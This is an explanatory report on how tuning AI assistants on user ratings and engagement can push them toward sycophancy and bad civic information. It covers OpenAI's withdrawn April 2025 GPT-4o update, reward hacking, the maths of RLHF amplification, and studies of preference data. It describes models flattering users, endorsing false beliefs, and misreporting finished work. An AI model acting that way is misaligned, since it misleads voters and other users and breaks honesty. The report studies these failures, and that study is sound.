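# Civic information quality in AI assistants tuned on user engagement and ratings

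## How assistants learn from users, and what good civic information is

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, or the search engine feature that writes an answer above the links. People ask these systems about nearly everything, including how to register to vote, who is on the ballot, what a bill would change and what happened in parliament this week. Developers shape the answers partly by learning from users, recording which answers they rate highly and which versions of a product they keep coming back to. It is an open question whether this makes answers about public life better or worse.

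### How many people ask

The best recent US figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February. It found that 49 percent of adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, when Pew worded the question a little differently, and 24 percent use them daily. Forty-two percent of all adults use them to search for information, and 13 percent use them to get news. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* gives the 42 percent as a share of chatbot users, but that share would be about twice as high.

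AI summaries in search reach more people than chatbots do. In a Pew survey, 60 percent of adults said they read them, and another 10 percent were not sure whether they ever had, which makes sense because the summaries appear without anyone asking for them.

Regular use for news is much rarer. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, surveys 48 markets each year. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts weekly use of standalone chatbots for news at 10 percent, up from 7 percent a year before. The United States saw no increase. Press Gazette gives the report's figures as 6 percent there and 4 percent in the UK. Pew's 13 percent is compatible with these figures because Pew asked whether people ever get news this way, while the Reuters Institute asked about weekly use. The Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only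 1 percent call AI their main source of news. Use for other purposes has grown faster. In the six countries covered by the Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), weekly use of any AI system rose from 18 to 34 percent in a year.

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), published by the newsletter caucusai, reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered US voters. Fifteen percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 62 percent said the same of Google Search. The 62 percent can't all be counted as readers of AI answers, because Google switches off its AI summaries for some news queries. When the democracy organisation States United tested election questions in February 2026 for *AI and Elections* (2026), Google replaced its written summaries with lists of links partway through the testing. The number of people who read an AI summary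 about an election is therefore unknown, at least outside Google.

### From example answers to rewards

A language model first learns from general text, which enables it to continue a passage but gives it no settled way of answering a question. Post-training gives it one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence. First, the developer trains the model on example answers, written by people or existing models, that show what a good response looks like. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

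People can't score every response in a training run, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to do it. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they choose, and train the reward model on many thousands of these choices until it can predict the preferred answer. That prediction serves as the score. The assistant learns to produce whatever people tend to choose, including traits that merely tend to accompany a good answer, such as a friendly tone.

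OpenAI uses several reward signals at once. The signals it lists cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

Assistants learn from human judgement through three sources. The first is paid raters, who compare answers using written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta object that these raters may not share ordinary users' priorities. They used the second source, ratings that users give in the product, in this case the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Users give about one heart per thousand messages, mostly in emotional chat, recommendations and personal writing. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict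 hearts, then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to that prediction, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Live users gave 9.7 percent more hearts at a weight of 0.1 than at zero, and 28 percent more at 0.3. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, helpfulness more steeply at the heavier weight, and the tone became noticeably bubbly. When the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, the model began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

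The third source is engagement metrics, such as conversation length or return visits. The clearest published cases come from entertainment chatbots. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on signals from users of the Chai app and used it to discard weak replies, which lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, made engagement the stated goal for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, but the main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. Predictions of whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up only helped to select training examples, because the raw behaviour was too noisy to rely on. Nie and colleagues distinguish these characters from assistants, which people expect to be truthful.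 These results show that engagement can steer a chat model, but not whether anyone tunes a general assistant this way.

Liking and engagement are hard to separate. In the Meta AI data, a user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a developer who trains on hearts is also, to some degree, training on return visits.

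All of these signals also help developers decide whether to launch a new version. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new model while the rest keep the old one, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model could forecast such results. Over ten versions, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They recommend using it to screen releases, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it would mostly measure positive tone.

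User ratings can shape an assistant through training or through the developer's choice of which candidate to ship. If a developer never trained on thumbs-up ratings but always shipped the candidate that received the most, its assistant would presumably drift in the same direction as one trained on them, only more slowly. When a developer uses the same signal for both purposes, as OpenAI did with thumbs data in the GPT-4o update it withdrew within days in April 2025, the launch test is poorly suited to catching errors introduced in training.

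### What a good civic answer contains

Civic information is what people need in order to vote, judge candidates and policies, follow public affairs and deal with public bodies. In the United States, much of it is intricate because election rules differ across fifty states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and the details change with every election cycle. Five qualities matter, and recent tests include a failure, or at least a hard case, for each.

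- It should be accurate. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, caught Meta's assistant twice giving Election Day 2026 as November 4. It is November 3.
- It should be current. DeepSeek's model answered some of the same study's questions with dates from the 2024 election, which had been right once.
- It should be complete. When States United asked who was running for governor of Arizona, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries named real candidates and left others out.
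- It should be well sourced, so that the reader can reach whoever is responsible for the fact. For a list of candidates that is the state election office. ChatGPT leaned on Wikipedia.
- It should be balanced, in the sense that comparable parties, positions and requests get comparable treatment. NPR's reporters posed as a liberal and a conservative voter and pressed five chatbots for names. Four of them gave each persona a list to match its politics, which is even treatment of the two voters, though each voter ended up with a one-sided answer.

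An answer can have some of these qualities and lack others. De la Fuente and colleagues have a separate category for answers whose core is correct but which could still lead to someone losing their vote, for example through a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. To tell such answers from sound ones, they scored the assistant against a ground truth, a set of checked answers compiled beforehand from official election sites and from reporting on pending lawsuits and bills. It included every deadline and exception that a voter would need.

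Balance can't be checked against an official source such as a secretary of state. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic options to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude gave her the partisan advice she asked for, recommending a vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a rival, Nithya Raman. Whether this was a lapse depends on whether a conservative would have received equal help, and on whether an assistant should recommend candidates at all.

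The public's standards are similar to the list above. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) polled 1,036 US adults on what makes information factual. Seventy-one percent said it was extremely or very important that the information explain how it was gathered. Sixty-three percent said the same about giving more than one viewpoint, and only 21 percent about including things they agree with. If people rated answers by these standards, tuning on their ratings would be good for civic information.

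### Why users cannot rate what they cannot check

Suppose a voter asks an assistant when her mail ballot has to arrive. The assistant praises her for planning ahead, gives a date, and explains in two clear lines how to sign the envelope. The date is three days too late, but she can't tell, and the rest of the answer is good, so she gives it a thumbs-up. Weeks later the election office rejects her ballot, and she might not find out. This example is invented, but NPR saw Claude give a voter in Michigan's 4th congressional district registration deadlines that fell after the real ones.

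The voter asked because she did not know the date, so her rating can reflect the answer's tone and clarity but not whether the date was right. A programmer who gets bad code from an assistant runs it and finds out within a minute, but the voter finds out only after the deadline has passed, when the developer is no longer collecting signals about the conversation. Nie and colleagues counted a conversation as continuing if the user replied within ten minutes, and they ran their A/B tests for seven days. Han and colleagues measured retention up to day fourteen. If a voter asks in September about a November deadline, all of these periods end before the deadline, and presumably few people go back to an old conversation to withdraw a thumbs-up.

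Collecting more ratings would not help much. Averaging many ratings cancels out random mistakes, but users who do not know the deadline will all miss an error in it.

Users may also like the right answer less than a worse one. States United point out that an assistant cannot match a voter's address to precinct maps in real time, so the responsible reply to "where is my polling place?" is to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. That reply resembles a refusal, and Han and colleagues found that their heart model lowered the scores of valid refusals because users seldom reward them. They were discussing unsafe requests, so applying the finding to civic questions is a guess, though a plausible one.

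Some users can judge whether an answer is right, including poll workers and policy specialists who know the answer already. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something did go wrong. The Reuters Institute reports that 42 percent of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source, and that they are more likely than search users to say they do it to verify. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to describe their own behaviour favourably. But a voter who checks the answer on the county's page before rating it gives a more useful rating, and a paid rater could do the same if the guidelines required it and allowed the time. A thumbs-up does not record whether the user checked. Many people also lack confidence in their ability to check. With the midterms approaching, 37 percent told AP-NORC that they found it difficult to know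 whether the information they came across was true.

Developers could test directly whether tuning on approval lowers civic information quality by training one model twice, with and without the approval signal, and scoring both versions against ground truth on civic questions. Outsiders mostly can't run that comparison, but they can audit the finished product with set questions and a written scoring scheme. Such an audit would measure how good the answers are, but not which part of the training made them so. Voters who are given the wrong date are unlikely to notice the error. A county clerk who opens a run of late ballots might suspect a problem sooner, but would not have seen the voters' conversations with the assistant.

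## OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained of flattery almost at once, and the company withdrew the update within days. Flattery is easier for users to notice than a wrong ballot deadline, which looks like any other date. OpenAI then published two accounts that describe in unusual detail how it trained the model partly on user ratings, tested the result and launched it despite the doubts of some of its own testers.

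OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation), which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

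OpenAI replaced the update, which staff called HH, with the previous version from late March, which they called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying."

### What changed in training

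The update combined work on memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, with work on fresher data and better use of user feedback. As part of the feedback work, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. When a second signal rewards pleasing people, an answer can lose points for flattery and still score higher overall. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

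The ratings' share of the blame is less clear than most retellings suggest. In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams reviewed the ingredients of HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In the second post, OpenAI more cautiously offers an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part". Retraining the model without each change in turn would separate the causes, but neither post reports such a test. GG is another reason for doubt, because if the March version was already too sycophantic, a reward signal that OpenAI added in April can't be the whole explanation.

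User ratings could still be a large part of the explanation if they had also shaped the earlier versions. In its first post, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models. In a blog post about OpenAI's second post, the programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both accounts can be true if the ratings had previously entered training less directly, but OpenAI doesn't say in either post whether they had.

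Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode treats it as reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. This fits the mechanism OpenAI describes, but the brief states as fact a causal link that OpenAI offers tentatively. The brief also points out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI did not yet have a launch test for it.

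### How the update passed review

OpenAI's offline evaluations score a candidate model's answers to fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The April candidate did well on them, including those that tested behaviour, but OpenAI later concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. No deployment evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

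OpenAI's safety evaluations concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help and on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. They mostly did not cover cases where the model tells an ordinary user that a poor plan is brilliant. OpenAI did measure deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but mainly to track progress over time, and a bad result would not normally have stopped a launch.

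In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people with HH were also more likely to come back daily. The test could not distinguish users who liked better answers from users who liked compliments. OpenAI's first post did not explain why a version that testers liked drew complaints online a few days later, except to say that the company had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may have enjoyed the compliments at first, then found them insincere after many repetitions. The people who complained may also have been unusual. OpenAI has not published the thumbs-up rate after launch, so the average user may have continued to like HH until the company removed it.

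The last check before launch came closest to catching the problem. In these "vibe checks", as OpenAI calls them, experienced staff spend time talking to the model. OpenAI says that some of them found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, since some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

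The two accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing, but they point to different failures. By OpenAI's account, the company lacked a clear warning, while by the employees' account, it had one and launched anyway. In either case, managers chose good metrics over the subjective judgement of a few people, which OpenAI has since called "the wrong call."

### Which promises OpenAI has visibly kept

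OpenAI promised to build sycophancy tests into its launch process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try certain models early, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In the first post, OpenAI also said that feedback would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and that users would be able to choose among several personalities.

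OpenAI introduced a sycophancy test within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model in August 2025, describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal to train directly against flattery. It also reports results from a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests with live users, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. The live results are more persuasive because a model trained to lower a score will tend to do well on a similar test, and OpenAI does not say how far the fixed test differed from the training score. The A/B tests also measured sycophancy itself, whereas the live test in April had measured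 only whether people liked the model.

The record for 2026 is harder to follow. Three system cards have no section on sycophancy in their tables of contents: OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) from May, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from July, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models. OpenAI may well still run the test. The three cards do list a set of mental health tests that includes emotional reliance, one of the topics that had been confined to research in April 2025. OpenAI announced new work in this area in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) and created evaluation sets for it. Emotional reliance is related to sycophancy but distinct from it, since an assistant can agree with everything a voter believes about a tax bill without the voter becoming attached to the assistant.

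System cards give only indirect evidence of whether a bad personality result would now stop a launch. In August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a simulated self-harm test, with the share of acceptable responses falling from 0.967 to 0.901. OpenAI released it anyway, saying it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave live data more weight than a warning from before the launch. This time, though, it was checking the live data for bad responses instead of counting satisfied users, which is a much better reason to overrule a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model before employees use it. OpenAI introduced these among its safeguards for a model with advanced hacking abilities, so they show that a behavioural test can now block a model but provide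 little evidence about whether flattery would.

OpenAI has also changed how it tests models before launch, using a method called deployment simulation. It takes real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, removes the last answer, and has the new model write another. An automated grader then labels unwanted behaviour in the new answers to forecast how often it would occur after release. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way across several GPT-5 models, tracking 20 kinds of behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast 10 percent less concealed uncertainty and about 30 percent less misreporting of finished work than with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.5 with real traffic, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5.

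A simulation like this might have caught HH if sycophancy was among the labels, because it uses real user prompts. But the earlier turns of each conversation come from the old model, so the simulation would understate the sycophancy of a new model that flatters more as a conversation goes on.

OpenAI's promise to communicate about updates is easier to check. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little detail. The August 2026 card gives separate safety scores for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant and links to the release notes for the June one. By late 2025 users could also choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The system cards are a poor source of evidence on early-access testing or on how much weight managers give to vibe checks.

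In its 2026 cards, OpenAI also uses user feedback to test new models, running them on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. In August it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60 percent compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on these and two other difficult sets of prompts. A complaint that a particular statement is false gives a developer a specific claim to check, which a thumbs-up does not, but the set contains only errors that somebody noticed.

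### Facts and politics went unmeasured

None of this shows how the April update affected answers about public life. OpenAI described the harm as affecting emotional support, impulsive decisions and mental health, and said one lesson was that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". OpenAI did not report in either post how often HH got facts wrong compared with GG, or whether it was more likely to agree with a user's political claims. A model that praised a soggy cereal cafe would probably also give in to a user who insisted that an election had been stolen. That is a guess, though, and a model can flatter a user's question and then answer it correctly.

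The closest published figures come from the GPT-5 launch, when OpenAI measured sycophancy and factual errors in the same models. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that the share of factual claims containing errors was 26 percent lower for the fast GPT-5 model than for GPT-4o, and the share of responses containing a major error was 44 percent lower. An automated grader scored the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 75 percent of claims. Sycophancy also fell, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways and OpenAI had trained it separately to hallucinate less, so the comparison doesn't show that reducing sycophancy reduced errors. It also leaves out HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier.

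### Engagement as a company goal

HH raises the question of how much OpenAI wants people to come back, and what it would give up for that. Statements from OpenAI staff partly answer it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company contracted an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, how many users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said OpenAI pays attention to return use because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." The company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

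The share of users who return daily can rise because an assistant has become more useful or because it has become more flattering, and a company can't tell which from that number alone. Returning users are reasonable evidence of usefulness, since people tend to abandon tools that don't work. But if the four employees are right about the A/B test, daily return also rose for HH, a version that OpenAI then judged unfit to keep.

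Reports of explicit usage targets come from leaks. In October 2025, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Such a target gives the people who choose between candidate models a reason to prefer the one that users come back to, and the employees say that had already happened with HH. The target does not prove that anyone put return visits into a reward signal.

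In December Altman followed with a "code red". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites unnamed people who described an internal memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal obtained the memo and, according to Newsday, reported that its priorities were speed, reliability and personalization. These are product qualities rather than usage targets, and personalization could help with civic questions, for instance if ChatGPT remembered a voter's county. But it relies on the kind of memory that OpenAI had found could sometimes make sycophancy worse. A week later, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said onstage that the effort was largely about improving "focus areas within the models" faster (Fortune, 2025).

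The code red also delayed OpenAI's work on advertising, which the company had not yet publicly acknowledged. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had been testing several types of ads, and describes references to ads that an engineer found in a test version of the Android app. Altman had once called the combination of ads and AI "sort of uniquely unsettling". Companies that sell subscriptions also want people to stay, but ad income generally grows with use, which gives a company that sells ads a reason to want each person to use its product more.

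Meta's researchers were open about pursuing engagement with their entertainment characters, which they kept separate from assistants. ChatGPT's uses are harder to separate, since the same default model may comfort someone at night and explain a ballot measure to them the next morning. OpenAI says it has a responsibility to adjust when so many people depend on a single system for guidance.

OpenAI has not always given its most attached users what they wanted. Their protests had saved GPT-4o once, but in January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model on February 13. Users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold. OpenAI said that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but the Times had reported hundreds of millions, so the true number could be several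 times higher. Even so, losing all of them would have barely affected a 5 percent growth target.

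## What human rating data reward

OpenAI never isolated how much its users' ratings contributed to the flattery of April 2025, and it keeps those ratings private. Other large datasets of people's choices between answers are public, and researchers have searched them for signs that people prefer an assistant that agrees with them. A recent mathematical analysis suggests that even a slight preference can matter, depending on how training uses it.

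### How training enlarges a slight preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. It separately analyses the two steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which are training the reward model and then training the assistant.

For the first step, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score, its reward, and makes the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

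P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

A reward model infers scores from raters' choices between pairs of answers. Equal scores correspond to each answer winning half the time, and a lead of 0.4 corresponds to winning about 60 percent of the time. If raters pick an answer that endorses a user's mistake over one that corrects it in 60 of 100 comparisons, the reward model learns to score the endorsement about 0.4 higher.

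In the second step, the developer adjusts the assistant to earn higher rewards while limiting how far it drifts from the model it started as, called the base model here. A number written β (beta) sets the balance, and a larger β means that training pushes harder for reward. In the ideal case, training reweights every answer the base model might give:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

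Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Shapira and colleagues use this formula to derive exactly how much any behaviour changes. The rate of agreement with false beliefs changes by the covariance, across the base model's answers, between agreeing and the weight exp(β × reward), divided by Z. Agreement therefore rises if agreeing answers have larger weights on average than corrections, and falls if they have smaller ones.

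Suppose a user wrongly believes that his state lets people register to vote on Election Day. The base model endorses the belief in 20 percent of its answers and corrects it in 80 percent. Assume for simplicity that every endorsement scores exactly 0.4 higher than every correction. With β at 2, each endorsement gains a relative weight of exp(0.8), or about 2.2. The total weights are then 44.5 for endorsements and 80 for corrections, so endorsements make up 36 percent of answers. With β at 5, the relative weight is about 7.4 and endorsements make up 65 percent. Raters favor endorsements by the same 60 to 40 in both cases, but training harder on their ratings makes endorsement the more common answer.

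A base model that endorses the belief only 2 percent of the time does so about 4 percent of the time after training with β = 2. This kind of training can only reweight answers the model already gives, and a model that is confident in the correct answer gives few wrong ones to reweight. In the theorem, the size of the shift is proportional to the share of endorsements times the share of corrections, which is 0.16 in the first case and about 0.02 in the second. This protection weakens as β increases. At β = 5, the same model would go from 2 to 13 percent. The protection is also likely to be weakest on the hardest civic questions, such as those about local deadlines and recently changed rules, because a model is likely to be less confident about them.

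These values of β and the reward are illustrations, not measurements from any assistant. Real rewards also vary within each group of answers. When β is large, a few endorsements with extremely high scores can outweigh many ordinary corrections, so agreement can rise even if corrections score higher on average.

To test how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual quiz questions and had the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates made sycophancy more common on the prompts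 where endorsements had scored higher and rarer on the others, so the same reward model could make an assistant more truthful on most questions and less truthful on the rest.

They propose subtracting an agreement penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from raising the rate of endorsement above the base model's. In the example, a penalty of 0.4 would exactly cancel the lead and keep the share at 20 percent for either value of β. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the rest of the training result the least. It doesn't correct the bad answers that the base model already gave 20 percent of the time.

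Shapira and colleagues prove this result but do not train an assistant with the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several responses. A developer using the penalty would need to detect agreement reliably, including agreement by omission or selective framing, and to know which beliefs are false. For election rules, the developer would have to keep a set of checked answers up to date. A disputed claim about tax policy may not involve a false belief, in which case the penalty would not apply.

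### How often people choose the agreeable answer

All of this depends on raters favouring agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), most of them at Anthropic, found early evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices, holding the others constant.

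Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response won, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a response win, which people tend to leave out when they cite the study as proof that raters prefer flattery to truth.

A separate test by Sharma and colleagues is closer to the case of the voter who can't check a deadline. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared corrections with persuasive responses that agreed with the user. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher in 45 percent of cases. Crowdworkers without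 internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

This was a hard test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing response as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers were also judging someone else's misconception, which should have made it easier to reject. An assistant's users, by contrast, rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than independent ratings do, because users who hold a false belief will tend to favour answers that confirm it. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings are riskier than the crowdworker data that researchers have mostly studied.

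The most detailed test so far is *From Preference Data to Personalization*, from October 2026. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judged the user's claim as well as the response, because a good answer will usually agree with a true claim. Simply counting the winning responses that agree with the user would therefore misclassify accuracy as flattery.

The study sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' responses; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. An automated grader labelled each claim's validity and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The agreement gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The table gives the gap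 in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall gaps weak. Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and many of the positive gaps occurred where agreement was warranted, as with valid factual claims. They conclude that the data don't support the simple view that annotators generally prefer flattery.

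That seems right about the story, but it makes the size of the gap seem a little less worrying than it should. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This is close to the 60 percent in the worked example, where hard training raised endorsement from 20 to 65 percent. The comparison is loose because the 59 percent covers both true and false claims, while the theorem concerns only false ones. Still, whether a gap of this size matters depends on how hard the developer trains on it, and the study examined raters' choices without training a model on them.

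The bottom row of the table is harder to dismiss. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. So the datasets do not all record the same preference for agreement. The result fits the conjecture about users rating answers to their own prompts, since Chatbot Arena voters do that and HH-RLHF crowdworkers played the part of a user. But HH-RLHF has the larger gap over all claims, which doesn't fit, and the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter picks a personal favourite while a Community Alignment annotator thinks more explicitly about values.

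The authors did this work at Meta, which has a commercial interest in learning from user feedback, and three of the nine also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results. They have published their code, so others can check the comparison. The grader was Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and two alternative graders found gaps in the same direction. In a separate check on 299 responses, the grading method matched the majority of three human annotators 92 percent of the time on whether a response agreed inappropriately. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a response that the majority did not. This check supports the yes-or-no judgement better than it supports the seven-step scale used to measure the gaps in the table.

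### Agreement that ratings did not cause

An assistant can also learn to agree with users without any human ratings. Some developers have a language model score answers against written criteria, called a rubric, whose wording can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for pleasant-sounding values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

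They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 such rubrics and on 20 opposite ones that discouraged the same values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the first set and 36.9 percent with the second, a difference of 2.95 points. A neutral rubric gave 37.9 percent, so the first set added only about two points. The researchers had chosen values likely to produce the effect, and with 20 random values the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a badly worded rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but it did not measure how often developers write such rubrics.

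Personalisation had a larger effect and required no training. The same researchers gave 14 models a set of 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a doubtful claim from a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. It rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the claim and the person making it. A long earlier conversation with personal content also raised agreement, while a long one about maths and science slightly lowered it.

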